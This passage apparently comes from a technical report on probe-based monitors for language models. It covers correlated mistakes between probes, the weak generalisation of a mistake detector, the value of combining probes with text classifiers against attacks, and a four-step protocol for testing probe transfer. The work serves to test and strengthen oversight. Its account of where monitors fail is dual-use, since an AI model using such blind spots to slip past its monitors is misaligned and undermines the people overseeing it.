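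Choosing models from different companies' families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 for mean-difference probes, but shared mistakes fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. For logistic regression probes, the correlation also fell, but shared mistakes rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The formula shows why accuracy can matter more than low correlation. In the example with 20% error rates, reducing the correlation from 0.28 to 0.18 would lower shared mistakes from 8.5% to 6.9%, while reducing both error rates to 15%, with the correlation still at 0.28, would lower them to 5.8%.

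Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to find mistakes among the claims that both probes accept. Its AUROC fell from 0.82 on familiar datasets to 0.64–0.66 on new ones, so it generalises poorly, like the probes it is meant to check.

Monitors may work better in combination when they are of different kinds. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier stopped more attacks than combining two text classifiers, even though the two text classifiers took more compute to run.

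### A test protocol for transfer

A developer who wants to use a probe on tasks without labels can rehearse the situation on tasks that have them. The evidence supports a test with four parts:

1. Leave out one whole task at a time and train on the rest. Closely related datasets, such as TriviaQA and Natural Questions, should be left out together. The developer should choose the layer, token position and type of probe using only the training tasks.
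2. Fix the sign and the threshold before looking at any labels from the target task, so that a reversed probe counts as a failure. The results should include recall and the false-alarm rate at the fixed threshold as well as AUROC. If the developer plans to adjust the threshold on unlabelled data in use, the test should include that step.
3. Give the model's output confidence the same test, with a threshold from the same training tasks, and compare which errors each method catches at a similar false-alarm rate.
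4. Report every task separately. AUROCs of 0.95 on four tasks and 0.30 on a fifth have a respectable mean of 0.82, but the monitor would be worse than useless on the fifth. For each task, the developer should also calculate precision at the rate of bad outputs expected in use.

The number of examples limits what such a test can establish. A probe that raises no false alarms on 300 good outputs could still have an underlying false-alarm rate of about 1%, or 990 false alarms in the example with 99,000 good outputs. The number of tasks matters even more. If a probe worked on all seven left-out tasks, and those were a random sample of the tasks it would meet in use, it could still fail on up to about 35% of new tasks, because a probe with that failure rate would pass all seven about 5% of the time.
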